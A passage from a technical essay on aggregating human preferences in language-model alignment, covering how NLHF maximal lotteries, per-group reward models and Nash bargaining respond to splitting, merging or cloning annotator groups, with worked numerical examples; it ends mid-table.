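Munos and colleagues say that the NLHF equilibrium changes smoothly with the mix of people. This is true of their example, in which, unusually, each of the three types of people has a definite preference about only one pair of responses and is evenly split on the other two. If the types have shares q1, q2 and q3, the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities q3, q2 and q1. This holds even if one type makes up 80 per cent of the population, because a type of any size cannot decide a comparison on which it is evenly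 split. When everyone has a full ranking, as in the three-group example, the equilibrium stops changing smoothly when one group's share reaches one half.

Reweighting often has no effect when one response wins clearly. Suppose x beats every other response by a margin of at least m. Moving a share t of the total weight from some groups to others changes any margin by at most 2t, so if t is less than m/2, x still beats everything and the policy stays the same. For example, if x wins every contest by 60 to 40, m is 0.20. A regrouping then has to move at least 10 percentage points of weight to change the policy.

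How often one response beats every other by majority, making it a majority winner, depends on the population. In Liu and co-authors' model of random rankings, which generalises the case where all rankings are equally likely, the probability that a majority winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, and with more annotators it falls faster. By contrast, Brandl and colleagues cite strong evidence that most real political electorates have a majority winner. They also cite simulations with 15 voters whose preferences follow a spatial model common in political science, where a majority winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three alternatives and 59 per cent with 50. Annotators probably agree more than random rankings would, but a language model has far more than 50 possible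 responses, so neither result establishes how often a majority winner exists in NLHF.

### Is the jump a defect?

Kim and co-authors think it is a problem when a majority's favourite gets all the probability, and they propose two axioms that rule this out. The first requires each response's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Maximal lotteries fail this whenever a majority winner leaves a minority's favourite with zero probability. The second axiom limits how likely a group can make its favourite by misreporting its lower preferences. The limit rises with the group's size and reaches certainty only if the group is the whole population. Maximal lotteries fail this too, since 51 per cent of people can make their shared favourite certain even without misreporting.

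Their alternative also uses only the pooled table, so regrouping doesn't change its result under head-count weights either. For each response, it finds the rival against which the response does worst and records the share of people who prefer the response to that rival. This share is an upper limit on the share who rank the response first, because anyone who ranks it first prefers it to every rival. The basic version of the method sets probabilities in proportion to these limits. In the three-group example, the limits are 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the same as the groups' shares. With weights of 20, 20 and 60 per cent, the method gives c a probability of 60 per cent, whereas the maximal lottery gives it 100 per cent.

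The match with the true shares is not always exact, because the pooled table loses information. All margins are zero if half of the people rank a, b, c and half rank c, b, a, but also if half rank b, a, c and half rank c, a, b. The favourites are a and c in the first population and b and c in the second, but any method that uses only the table has to treat the two alike. The basic version gives each response a probability of one third in both cases.

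Proportional policies can also give fewer people the response they prefer. With two responses and a 60–40 split, always following the majority satisfies 60 per cent of people, while a proportional policy satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent on average. Brandl and colleagues cite a 1977 comparison by Fishburn and Gehrlein in which majority rule gave higher expected voter satisfaction than the proportional rule. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves their method towards the majority winner. In an experiment with 1,000 simulated evaluators and ten colours, they found a clear trade-off between proportionality and how often the trained model's answers were preferred to the original model's.

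### Extra copies that do not help

An additional copy of a group may not benefit that group if it is still short of a majority. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to every registered body, such as a union or a professional association, and each of the three groups has three bodies. The maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Then a fourth body registers with group 3's ranking of c, a, b, and the groups' weights become 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The probability of c, group 3's first choice, rises to 40 per cent, but so does the probability of b, its last choice, while the probability of a falls to 20 per cent.

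Group 3's favourite response (c) and its worst (b) have each gained 6.7 percentage points, and its middle response (a) has lost 13.3. If the group values c at 1, b at 0 and a at u, its expected value changes by 0.067 − 0.133u. The group therefore loses if it values its middle response more than half as much as its favourite (u > 0.5).

The next table continues the count for a group with u = 0.8.

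| Bodies for group 3 | a | b | c | Expected value to group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 9.1% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0% | 0 to 50% | 50 to 100% | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

The fourth and fifth bodies make this group worse off. The sixth creates a tie that could be resolved either way, and only the seventh guarantees a gain. A group that deliberately registers extra bodies would therefore have to keep adding them until it had a majority, or risk ending up worse off than before.

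This seems to conflict with a known result. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, prove that joining never hurts a group under maximal lotteries. The difference is in how they measure harm. They compare a draw from the new lottery with an independent draw from the old one, and ask which is more often better. In the example with a fourth body, group 3 prefers the new draw in these cases:

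- The new draw is c and the old one is a or b: 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.267.
- The new draw is a and the old one is b: 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.067.

It prefers the old draw in these:

- The old draw is c and the new one is a or b: 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.200.
- The old draw is a and the new one is b: 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.133.

Both totals are one third, and the two draws are the same in the remaining third of cases. By this measure, the fourth body neither helped nor harmed the group.

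The proof of the theorem is short. Let q be the lottery before the newcomers join and p the lottery afterwards. Write M_old(p, q) for the expected number of votes by which the existing participants favour a draw from p over a draw from q. Define M_new for the newcomers and M_all for everybody in the same way. Since M_all is the sum of the other two, and swapping the lotteries reverses the sign,

M_new(p, q) = M_all(p, q) − M_old(p, q) = M_all(p, q) + M_old(q, p).

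The first term on the right cannot be negative, because p is maximal for everybody. The second cannot be negative, because q is maximal for the existing participants. So the newcomers as a whole never prefer the old lottery, though some of them may still lose if they disagree among themselves.

The proof also explains the exact tie. The expected margin of p against itself is zero. This is an average of p's margins against the responses it uses, and none of these can be negative, so each is zero. The same holds for q. If p and q both use all three responses, both terms in the proof are therefore zero. As long as the cycle remains, extra copies of group 3 produce a tie by this measure, whichever two rows we compare.

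Whether group 3 gains in expected value depends on how strongly it prefers some responses to others. The new lottery gives the group its favourite more often (40 per cent against 33.3) but gives it one of its top two responses less often (60 per cent against 66.7). The theorem rules out only the case where an extra body makes the group worse off whatever the strength of its preferences. Some rules lack even this guarantee. Moulin (1988) proved that people can sometimes do better by staying away if a rule always names a single winner and always chooses a response that beats every other by majority when there is one.

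*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives a reason for caution about the measure, which can compare two lotteries but cannot always put several in order. Suppose a person ranks a, b, c, d from best to worst. By this measure, the person is indifferent between b for certain and a coin toss between a and d, and also between that coin toss and one between b and c. Yet the person prefers b for certain to the coin toss between b and c.

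They also ask whether a rule could make joining strictly beneficial, by this measure, for anyone who is not already fully satisfied. With four or more responses, no rule can do this if it treats all people and all responses alike and never selects a lottery that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. With up to three responses, rules that meet all these conditions exist, so the tie in the three-group example is specific to maximal lotteries.

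Because each response's probability depends on the other two responses, maximal lotteries also fail monotonicity, which requires that a response never become less likely because people rank it higher. In the earlier example of 100 people in groups of 40, 35 and 25, suppose that five members of group 3 initially rank the responses c, b, a. The margins of a over b, b over c and c over a are then 0.20, 0.50 and 0.20, and a has a probability of 55.6 per cent. If these five people move a above b, a's probability falls to 50 per cent, because the larger margin of a over b raises c's probability from 22.2 to 30 per cent.

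### Recruitment sets the weights

These effects can occur even if no one declares groups. Munos and colleagues stress that an ideal preference model does not depend on how the developer samples prompts and responses, but it does depend on how the developer samples people. Showing annotators one response more often doesn't change the payoff table, whereas recruiting more annotators from one constituency has the same effect as cloning that constituency.

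The experiments by Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the mechanism. For each data point, they picked two colours at random, drew an individual from a specified population and recorded which colour that individual preferred. Each group's share of the population therefore set its weight in the preference table.

Suppose the population consists of groups 1, 2 and 3 in their original shares, but the developer recruits group 3 at twice the rate of the others. For every 40 annotators from group 1 there are 35 from group 2 and 50 from group 3, so the weights are 32, 28 and 40 per cent. The probabilities of a, b and c change from 50, 20 and 30 to 20, 36 and 44 per cent. At three times the rate, group 3 supplies half of the annotators, and b and c tie head to head. At any higher rate c is certain, although only a quarter of the population ranks it first.

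A sample's majority can also differ from the population's by chance. If 52 per cent of the population prefers x to y and a developer recruits 100 annotators at random, a majority of them will prefer y about 31 per cent of the time. With 1,000 annotators, this happens about 10 per cent of the time.

A developer who knows that group 3 is over-represented can give its comparisons less weight. For example, if group 3 is sampled at twice the proper rate, each of its comparisons should count half. But this requires knowing who belongs to group 3. Group labels are irrelevant under head-count weighting when everybody takes part, but a developer may need them to achieve head-count weighting from a skewed sample.

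The weights also have to be the same for every pair of responses. Suppose doctors rank x, y, z and nurses rank y, z, x. If only doctors compare x with y, only nurses compare z with x, and both compare y with z, then in the data x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, all unanimously. The maximal lottery then picks each response a third of the time, including z, even though every doctor and nurse prefers y to z. With any single set of weights for the two professions, z would never appear. This can happen even when the overall balance of annotators is correct, so a developer has to check who compared each pair.

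## What is lost when a merged group is given a single preference model?

Head-count weighting makes grouping irrelevant only if each group's entries in the payoff table are the exact average of its members' preferences. Developers often use something simpler, such as the group's majority preference or one reward model fitted to all its members. Merging two groups can then change the policy even though every person keeps the same weight.

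### Majority labels

Suppose nine people choose between responses x and y, in three groups of three.

| Group | Members' choices | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, x, y | x |
| 2 | x, x, y | x |
| 3 | y, y, y | y |

Five of the nine people prefer y. If the developer averages over people, y has a margin of 5/9 − 4/9, or about +0.11, and NLHF always answers y. If the developer keeps one label per group and averages the labels, x has a margin of 2/3 − 1/3, or about +0.33, and NLHF always answers x. The groups are the same size, so weighting by head-count and weighting groups equally give the same weights, and the choice between them does not explain the reversal. The reversal happens because the labels leave out one vote for y in group 1 and another in group 2. Population-consistency does not rule this out, since the three groups do not share a winner.

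Larger groups allow bigger distortions. To win, x needs just over half of the members in just over half of the groups. With five groups of five, 9 of the 25 people are enough, and with many large groups the share needed falls towards a quarter.

Many developers train on majority verdicts alone. If one vote covers all annotators, grouping has no effect. But a developer who shows each comparison to a small panel and keeps only the panel's verdict has in effect created groups. On average, random panels exaggerate a majority but don't reverse it. If a share p of a large population prefers y, a random panel of three favours y with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 58.3 per cent when p is 5/9 (55.6 per cent). A systematic reversal would require people to be sorted into panels by opinion, which could happen if each panel comes from a single workplace or language community.

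In the running example, groups of 40, 35 and 25 people rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, respectively. Everyone within a group agrees, so majority labels lose no information while the groups stay separate. The next table shows what happens if the developer merges groups before taking the labels. All figures are percentages, and groups are weighted by head count throughout.

| Groups merged | Majority ranking of the merged group | Its weight | a | b | c |
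|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 and 2 | a, b, c | 75 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | a, b, c | 65 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | b, c, a | 60 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All three | none (a cycle) | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

When two groups merge, the larger one outvotes the smaller wherever they disagree. The merged group then has the larger group's ranking and the weight of both. After groups 2 and 3 merge, the 25 members of group 3 count as supporters of b, their last choice.

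### One reward model per group

The Bradley–Terry model turns a reward gap into a choice probability by this formula:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x) − r(y).

A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 4 gives 98 per cent. The curve flattens as the gap grows, so doubling the gap from 4 to 8 adds less than two percentage points.

Suppose half of group A has a gap of +4 between x and y, and the other half has a gap of −1. If the developer models the halves separately, the mean gap is 1.5. A single model for the whole group has to match the group's average choice probability, which is (0.982 + 0.269)/2, or about 0.625, and corresponds to a gap of only 0.51.

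Suppose there is also a group B, half as large as A, whose members all have a gap of −1.2. The two halves of A (A1 and A2) and group B each contain a third of the people. The developer fits one reward model to each group entered, averages the gaps, weighted by head count, and trains the policy towards the response with the higher average reward.

| Groups entered | Fitted gaps | Average gap | Response chosen |
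|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | 4, −1, −1.2 | +0.60 | x |
| A1, A2 with B | 4, −1.10 | +0.60 | x |
| A1 with A2, B | 0.51, −1.2 | −0.06 | y |
| A1 with B, A2 | 0.43, −1 | −0.04 | y |
| Everyone together | −0.02 | −0.02 | y |

Merging A2 with B changes almost nothing, because their members make nearly the same choices. Merging A1 with either A2 or B reverses the result. The last row uses one model for everybody, which is ordinary reward learning.

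Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out how much influence each person has on a pooled model. They assume that rewards are linear in a response's features and that the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward then points in the direction of a weighted average of individual rewards. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks the first response of a pair. This product is 0.197 when the person's rewards for the two responses differ by 1, and 0.018, about an eleventh as much, when they differ by 4. So people who supply equal numbers of comparisons can have very unequal influence on the fitted reward.

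The effect can be large even with two responses. In an example based on one by Aouad and colleagues, 70 per cent of people have a gap of +1 in favour of one response over the other, and 30 per cent have a gap of −10. The average gap is −2.3, but a pooled model still favours that response because people choose it about 51 per cent of the time.

The average gap is a debatable target. A Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently someone chooses x over y, and a person can be consistent without caring much about the outcome. Averaging gaps also treats one person's unit of reward as worth the same as another's. In the example with groups A and B, y wins 50.6 per cent of all choices, so someone who thinks the majority should decide would prefer the merged answer, while someone who wants to maximise average reward would prefer the split one.

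A developer who does want the average reward cannot generally recover it from pooled comparisons. The following populations all choose x about 62.5 per cent of the time:

- Everyone has a gap of 0.51.
- Half have a gap of 4 and half have a gap of −1, so the mean is 1.5.
- About 63.7 per cent have a gap of 4 and the rest have a gap of −20, so the mean is about −4.7.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that any algorithm's error can be arbitrarily large, even with only two annotators, two responses and exact pooled frequencies. Linking several choices to the same person helps. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences, but two are enough to identify the mix of preference types under mild structural conditions.

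Aouad and colleagues propose a method that does not model groups. Their sign estimator fits rewards whose ordering agrees with as many observed choices as possible, ignoring the size of the reward gaps. It recovers the ordering by average reward if individual deviations from the average are symmetric. The gaps of 4, −1 and −1.2 are far from symmetric around their mean of 0.6, so in that example the method would choose y even though x has the higher average reward.

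NLHF uses choice probabilities instead of reward gaps. With two responses, a merged Bradley–Terry model reproduces the group's average choice probability, so merging does no harm. With three or more responses, the model may not be able to match the group's average for every pair at once. Suppose the developer merges groups 2 and 3 of the running example and fits one Bradley–Terry model to their 60 members, using the same number of comparisons for each pair.

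| Pair | Actual share of the merged group | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| c over a | 100% | 82% |
| b over a | 58% | 76% |
| c over b | 42% | 59% |

Once the developer adds the 40 people in group 1, who all rank a, b, c, a beats b by 54.4 to 45.6 and c by 50.6 to 49.4 in the payoff table. NLHF would then always answer a, although 60 of the 100 people prefer c to a. If the developer used majority labels for the merged group instead, NLHF would always answer b. If the developer kept the mixture of opinions, it would give a, b and c their original shares of 50, 20 and 30 per cent. The method of summarising a merged group can therefore decide the outcome, although a's lead over c is thin and a slightly different fit would restore the cycle.

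### Transforming preferences before or after pooling

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of games that helps explain these examples. Each game replaces the NLHF payoff P(x over y) with Ψ(P(x over y)), where the developer chooses the function Ψ. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the game is NLHF. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), and people's preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, the game gives the standard RLHF objective. If Ψ is a step function that jumps to a higher value when the probability passes one half, the game amounts to majority labelling.

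Because P here is the share of all individuals who prefer x, the developer pools first and transforms afterwards. Regrouping people then has no effect under head-count weights, whatever Ψ is. The choice of Ψ can still affect the policy. For the running example, the percentages are:

| Ψ, applied after pooling | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged probability | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Log-odds | 51.7 | 19.1 | 29.2 |
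| Step function (−1, 0 at a tie, +1) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

If the developer transforms each group's preferences first and pools them afterwards, the payoff is the sum of w(g) × Ψ(P_g) over the groups. Consider a group made of two parts, with shares w and 1 − w and choice probabilities p and q. Merging the parts leaves the payoff unchanged only if

Ψ(wp + (1 − w)q) = wΨ(p) + (1 − w)Ψ(q).

This holds for all shares and probabilities only if Ψ is a straight line. The equation fails in the nine-person example, where Ψ is a step function. It also fails in the example with groups A and B, where Ψ is the log-odds because a Bradley–Terry gap is the log-odds of the choice probability.

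Transforming before pooling also removes a guarantee. Shi and colleagues prove that the game always selects a response that beats every other by majority, when there is one, if and only if Ψ gives every probability below one half a lower payoff than one half, and every probability above one half a payoff at least as high as one half. Both the step function and the log-odds qualify. But the proof concerns pooled probabilities. In the nine-person example and in the example with A1, A2 and B entered separately, a majority of choices favour y, yet transforming before pooling selects x.

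Shi and colleagues also treat errors in a learned preference model as a kind of transformation. Even large errors do not displace a majority winner if the model keeps every pairwise contest on the correct side of one half and scores each response at exactly one half against itself. These conditions are a useful test for a merged group's model. The Bradley–Terry merger of groups 2 and 3 fails the test because it lowers the share preferring c to a in the full table from 60 per cent to 49.4 per cent.

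If the developer applies the log-odds to each group separately, a small unanimous group could also outweigh everybody else, because log-odds grow without limit as a group approaches unanimity. After pooling, a group with 1 per cent of the weight can move a choice probability by at most one percentage point. Penalising large rewards during fitting would limit the problem, but the group's influence would then depend partly on the strength of the penalty.

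### How many groups to model

A developer who models groups separately must decide how many there are. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical approach as clustering annotators by demographics or by inferred preferences and fitting one reward model to each cluster. Published methods differ in how they set the number of clusters, K.

Several methods take the number of groups, K, as given. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) alternates between assigning users to K clusters and refitting a reward model for each, then trains the policy for whichever cluster is worst off. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) assigns each user to whichever of K reward functions best predicts that user's choices. *PAL* (2024) represents each user as a weighted mix of K prototypes, which avoids forcing people into a single cluster. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) keeps separate groups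 but learns a common set of features from everyone's data.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) claims to find the best number of clusters while learning which cluster each user belongs to, but its setup already divides the users into K clusters. Goodness of fit on the training data cannot determine the number by itself, because adding a reward function never makes the best achievable fit worse, so this criterion would allow one cluster per person.

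Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, choose the number of clusters, K, with a silhouette score, which measures how cleanly clusters separate and has a maximum of 1. They tried two to six clusters and chose three, which scored only 0.199. They had built their data from three types of simulated rater, who favoured concise, detailed or technical answers, so they knew three was the right number, but the right number for real annotators is not known in advance.

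They then compared one pooled reward model with three separate ones on the same data, which consisted of 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters.

| Inferred cluster | One model | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 46.9% | 67.9% |

Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping conflicting preferences apart. But the pooled model did worse than chance, and a model that had correctly learned the majority's choice on each pair should score at least 50 per cent. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from comparison with a poor pooled model. The experiment also trained only reward models, not a policy.

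Aouad and colleagues varied the number of clusters, K, more systematically. They used a language model to simulate 200 people from detailed survey answers, estimated its choice probabilities on 43,834 pairs of responses, and fitted a reward function to each simulated person. They then sampled 4,000 users from these 200, with repeats, and drew five comparisons for each. They ran the clustering algorithm from *MaxMin-RLHF* with 1, 2, 3 and 5 clusters and measured how far the resulting average reward was from the true one. Two clusters did better than one, but the results worsened at three and five. They suggest that smaller clusters made the estimates noisier or that the algorithm settled on poor solutions. Five comparisons per user is also very little evidence for assigning people to clusters.

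The description doesn't make clear how to weight the clusters. The pseudocode averages the K reward functions equally, while the accompanying text weights each by its number of users. The two methods give different averages whenever the clusters differ in both size and preferences.

*PrefMoE* (2026) also varies K, using one, two and four component models with the same labels from 100 annotators. It reports that four components capture most of the recoverable diversity in 2,000 comparisons. However, the tasks are simulated control problems, and the components specialise in types of comparison, so they need not correspond to groups of people.

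These three experiments show that the number of clusters can change a learned reward when the data stay the same. None of them computes an equilibrium policy, so they don't measure the size of the effect on a policy trained with NLHF.

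## How do Nash bargaining and other welfare rules respond to the number of groups?

NLHF averages people's preferences before finding an equilibrium, so group labels don't affect the result once the weights are right. Bargaining methods keep a separate value for each group and combine the values at the end. If every group has equal weight, people listed as more groups therefore get more total weight. Weighting groups by head count fixes this for exact copies, but not for groups whose members disagree.

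### The Nash product

Let u_g(π) be the expected value of policy π to group g, and let d_g be what the group gets if there is no agreement. The list of these fallback values is the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible policy that maximises

(u_1(π) − d_1)^α_1 × (u_2(π) − d_2)^α_2 × … × (u_n(π) − d_n)^α_n,

among policies that leave no group below its fallback. The exponents α_g are the groups' bargaining weights, and only their ratios matter. In the symmetric version they are all equal.

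Nash derived the symmetric two-player version of his solution from four axioms, which *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) lists. The solution must not depend on the units or zero points of the players' values. It must not be possible to make one player better off without making another worse off. Removing options that the players would not have chosen must not change the solution. Players in identical positions must get the same. This last axiom, symmetry, applies to every entry on the list of players, including both entries for a constituency that is listed twice.

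A developer can compute the bargaining solution without modelling anyone's moves, unlike a Nash equilibrium. The two give different outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to defect. With that as the disagreement point, the bargaining solution is for both to cooperate, because the product of their gains over that point, (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, is the largest available.

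### What an extra copy does

Suppose group A wants response a, group B wants response b, and each values the other's response at zero, which is also the fallback. If p is the probability of a, the gains are p and 1 − p. Enter A as k identical groups with equal exponents, and the product becomes

p^k × (1 − p).

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives k/p = 1/(1 − p), so p = k/(k + 1). One entry gives A's response a probability of 1/2, two give 2/3 and three give 3/4.

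NLHF with equal-group weights reacts much more sharply than Nash bargaining to an added entry. If groups A and B have one entry each, their preferred options tie, and a second entry for A raises the probability of A's option to 1. Maximizing the Nash product never reduces the probability of B's option to zero, because the whole product would then be zero.

The running example shows the same contrast with three groups. Group 1 ranks a, b, c; group 2 ranks b, c, a; and group 3 ranks c, a, b. Suppose each group values its first, second and third choices at 1, ½ and 0, with a fallback of 0. The percentages are:

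| How the groups enter | Nash product: a, b, c | Maximal lottery: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Head-count weights of 40, 35, 25 | 38.3, 43.3, 18.3 | 50, 20, 30 |
| Equal weights | 33.3 each | 33.3 each |
| Group 3 twice, equal weights | 33.3, 8.3, 58.3 | 0, 0 to 50, 50 to 100 |
| Group 3 three times, equal weights | 31.0, 0, 69.0 | 0, 0, 100 |

With three entries, group 3 gets an expected value of 0.85, but groups 1 and 2 still get about 0.31 and 0.34.

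An extra copy can lower a group's expected value under maximal lotteries, but not under the Nash product. Let S(π) be the logarithm of the product before the copy joins, and G(π) the copied group's gain. Let x be the old solution and y the new one. Since x maximises S, S(x) ≥ S(y). Since y maximises S + log G, S(y) + log G(y) ≥ S(x) + log G(x). Adding the two inequalities gives log G(y) ≥ log G(x). The same argument applies to each further copy, so copying is a safer strategy for a group under the Nash product than under NLHF.

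A good compromise is one of two things that can limit what the copy gains. Suppose there is also a response m that both A and B value at 0.8. If B has one entry, the policy always gives m as long as A has no more than four. When A has five, the probability of m falls to 83 per cent and that of a rises to 17 per cent. NLHF with equal-group weights would switch to a at A's second entry, because A prefers a to m and its entries would then hold two thirds of the weight.

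The fallback also limits how much extra entries can help a group. Suppose the parties keep the existing model if they fail to agree, and this model gives a and b 40 per cent of the time each and something useless otherwise. The groups are bargaining over only the last 20 per cent, so with one, two and three entries for A, the probability of a is 50, 53.3 and 55 per cent. The choice of fallback can therefore matter more than the number of entries, and it is often debatable. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, discusses two candidates for a setting without actual negotiations. One is the outcome if everyone pursues their own goals, and the other is the outcome if everyone picks a threat to improve their bargaining position. He shows that bargaining from threats can leave a party worse off than it would be without any compromise or threats.

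### The joint-bargaining paradox

Bargaining theorists have known for decades that merging, which gives up an entry, hurts the players who merge. Suppose three equal bargainers divide a sum of money and get nothing if they disagree. Each gets a third. If two of them merge and bargain as one, there are only two players, and each player gets half. The pair's combined share falls from two thirds to one half, and each member's share falls from a third to a quarter. This result, Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox, contradicts the common intuition, familiar from trade unions, that people become stronger by bargaining together.

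Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, extend the Nash solution to coalitions by treating each coalition as a single player with its members' aggregated preferences. They find that forming a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everybody agrees. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reports their explanation from a later article, *A group bargaining solution* (2004). Each bargainer has a "right to talk", and a merger reduces several rights to one, which strengthens the outsiders.

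Merging can benefit players when bargaining isn't pure. Suppose again that three players divide 1, but players 1 and 2 could secure 0.8 together without player 3. The ordinary Nash product leaves out this option because neither player has it alone, so the pair gets two thirds in total. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, keep the product of gains over individual fallbacks but add what coalitions could get as a constraint. The pair must then receive at least 0.8, so the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the two merge, the 0.8 becomes the merged player's own fallback. The merged player keeps that amount and splits the remaining 0.2 equally with player 3, ending with 0.9 instead of 0.8.

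Chae and Heidhues describe another such case in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*. Two cable operators in separate markets each negotiate with a broadcaster over carrying its signal. Merging can strengthen them, and each negotiation still has two parties afterwards. To see where a gain could come from, suppose each deal is worth 1, the broadcasters care only about expected money, and each operator values income at its square root, as a cautious person might. An operator bargaining alone maximises √x × (1 − x) and gets a third. If the two operators merge and share all income equally, a breakdown in one market still leaves them with the income from the other. They therefore have less to fear from a breakdown, and their share in each market rises to 46 per cent.

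Vidal-Puga asks what happens if merged players keep their rights to talk. In his model, a randomly chosen member of each coalition makes a proposal, and the other members accept or reject it. Once every coalition has accepted a proposal, a lottery picks one of them, and the other coalitions vote on it. If it is rejected, bargaining either starts again or continues without the coalition that proposed it. A coalition's chance of having its proposal picked is proportional to its size, rather than equal for all coalitions as in an earlier version of the model. A player who joins a coalition therefore gives up no influence over which proposals come to a vote.

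He applies both versions to an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis (2003). Three players can produce about 5.19 together. Players 1 and 2 can get 1 each alone and, because of their private information, only 2 as a pair. The expected payoffs are:

| | Players 1 and 2, each | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone separate | 1.135 | 2.917 |
| 1 and 2 merged, with one right to talk | 1.125 | 2.938 |
| 1 and 2 merged, with two rights to talk | 1.167 | 2.854 |

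Each member loses about 0.01 from the merger with one right to talk but gains about 0.03 with two, so the paradox disappears. When three players simply divide 1, Vidal-Puga's formula gives each a third whether or not two of them merge. These are the players' expected payoffs in an equilibrium where they accept every proposal, and the theorem assumes that such an equilibrium exists.

When a group's bargaining rights grow with its membership, it can also gain by adding a member who contributes nothing. In Vidal-Puga's example, players 1 and 2 must agree in order to share a payoff of 1, and each expects 1/2. If player 2 brings in player 3, who adds nothing, the shares become 4/12 for player 1, 7/12 for player 2 and 1/12 for player 3. Vidal-Puga accepts this result as realistic, citing the bargaining advantage of someone who has to check with a spouse before agreeing. In a system that counts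 registered members, though, it gives groups a reason to pad their membership.

### Why a shared policy differs from a divided sum

The players in these examples divide money, so each new player is another person to pay, whereas a policy is shared and every member of a group gets its full benefit. This difference has little effect when groups merge. Suppose two groups both want *a*. If they merge, the probability of *a* falls from 2/3 to 1/2, a loss of a quarter for everyone in them, just as the two merging bargainers each lose a quarter of their money.

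Adding a like-minded bargainer has different effects when dividing money and when choosing a policy. If a bargainer who holds half of a sum of money is joined by a second, genuine bargainer on the same side, each of them gets a third. With a policy, the arrival of a second group that wants outcome a raises the probability of a from 1/2 to 2/3, and both groups benefit from the whole increase. So a person dividing money gains from allies only if they are fictitious or hand over their share, while a group bargaining over an AI system's policy gains from every like-minded group on the list, genuine or not.

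### Exponents with a fixed total

The obvious repair is to give each constituency a fixed total exponent, which its entries have to share. If a group with exponent w and gain x enters as two identical groups with exponents w/2, then

x^(w/2) × x^(w/2) = x^w,

and the product is the same as before. In the two-group case, A's entries share an exponent of 1/2 and a stays at 50 per cent, however many there are. In the joint-bargaining paradox, a merged pair with exponent 2/3 keeps two thirds of the money.

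Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proves that the two-person solutions satisfying all of Nash's axioms except symmetry are exactly those that arise from the symmetric solution through replication. An exponent ratio of 2 to 1, for example, gives the same result as equal exponents with two copies of one player and one of the other. A developer who gives every entry the same exponent therefore still weights the groups, through the number of entries each group has.

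Anbarci and Sun credit Harsanyi and Selten (1972) with proposing and axiomatising these asymmetric solutions. Harsanyi and Selten studied bargaining in which each player may be one of several types, with different values, and the others know only the probability of each. Treutlein sets out their axioms in an appendix. One of them requires that the solution stay the same if we divide a type into two that differ only in name and divide its probability between them. Equal exponents violate this axiom, because the split type would count twice. The axiom leads to a product in which each type's exponent is its probability. A type with probability 0.6 contributes x^0.6, and if we split it into types with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, they contribute x^0.2 × x^0.4, which also equals x^0.6.

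For stakeholder groups, the natural counterpart of a type's probability is the chance that a randomly drawn person belongs to the group, which makes each group's exponent proportional to its head count. This is only an analogy, because Harsanyi and Selten's types are alternative versions of one player, only one of which is real, whereas stakeholder groups all exist at once. Someone who thinks that professions or communities deserve an equal say regardless of size could accept the axiom for types and reject it for groups, but would then need another way to decide what counts as one community.

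Head-count exponents in Nash bargaining protect less against splitting and merging than head-count weights do in NLHF, because the exponents work only if the members of each group have the same gain, as well as exact group averages. The logarithm of the Nash product is the sum over groups of w_g × log(gain of g), so the method transforms each group's gain before pooling. As with the transformations in the previous section, merging is neutral only if the transformation is a straight line, and the logarithm is curved.

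The running example, with head-count exponents of 40, 35 and 25, shows how large the effect can be. Merge groups 2 and 3, give the merged group an exponent of 60, and use the exact average of its 60 members' values:

| | Groups 2 and 3 separate | Groups 2 and 3 merged |
|---|---|---|
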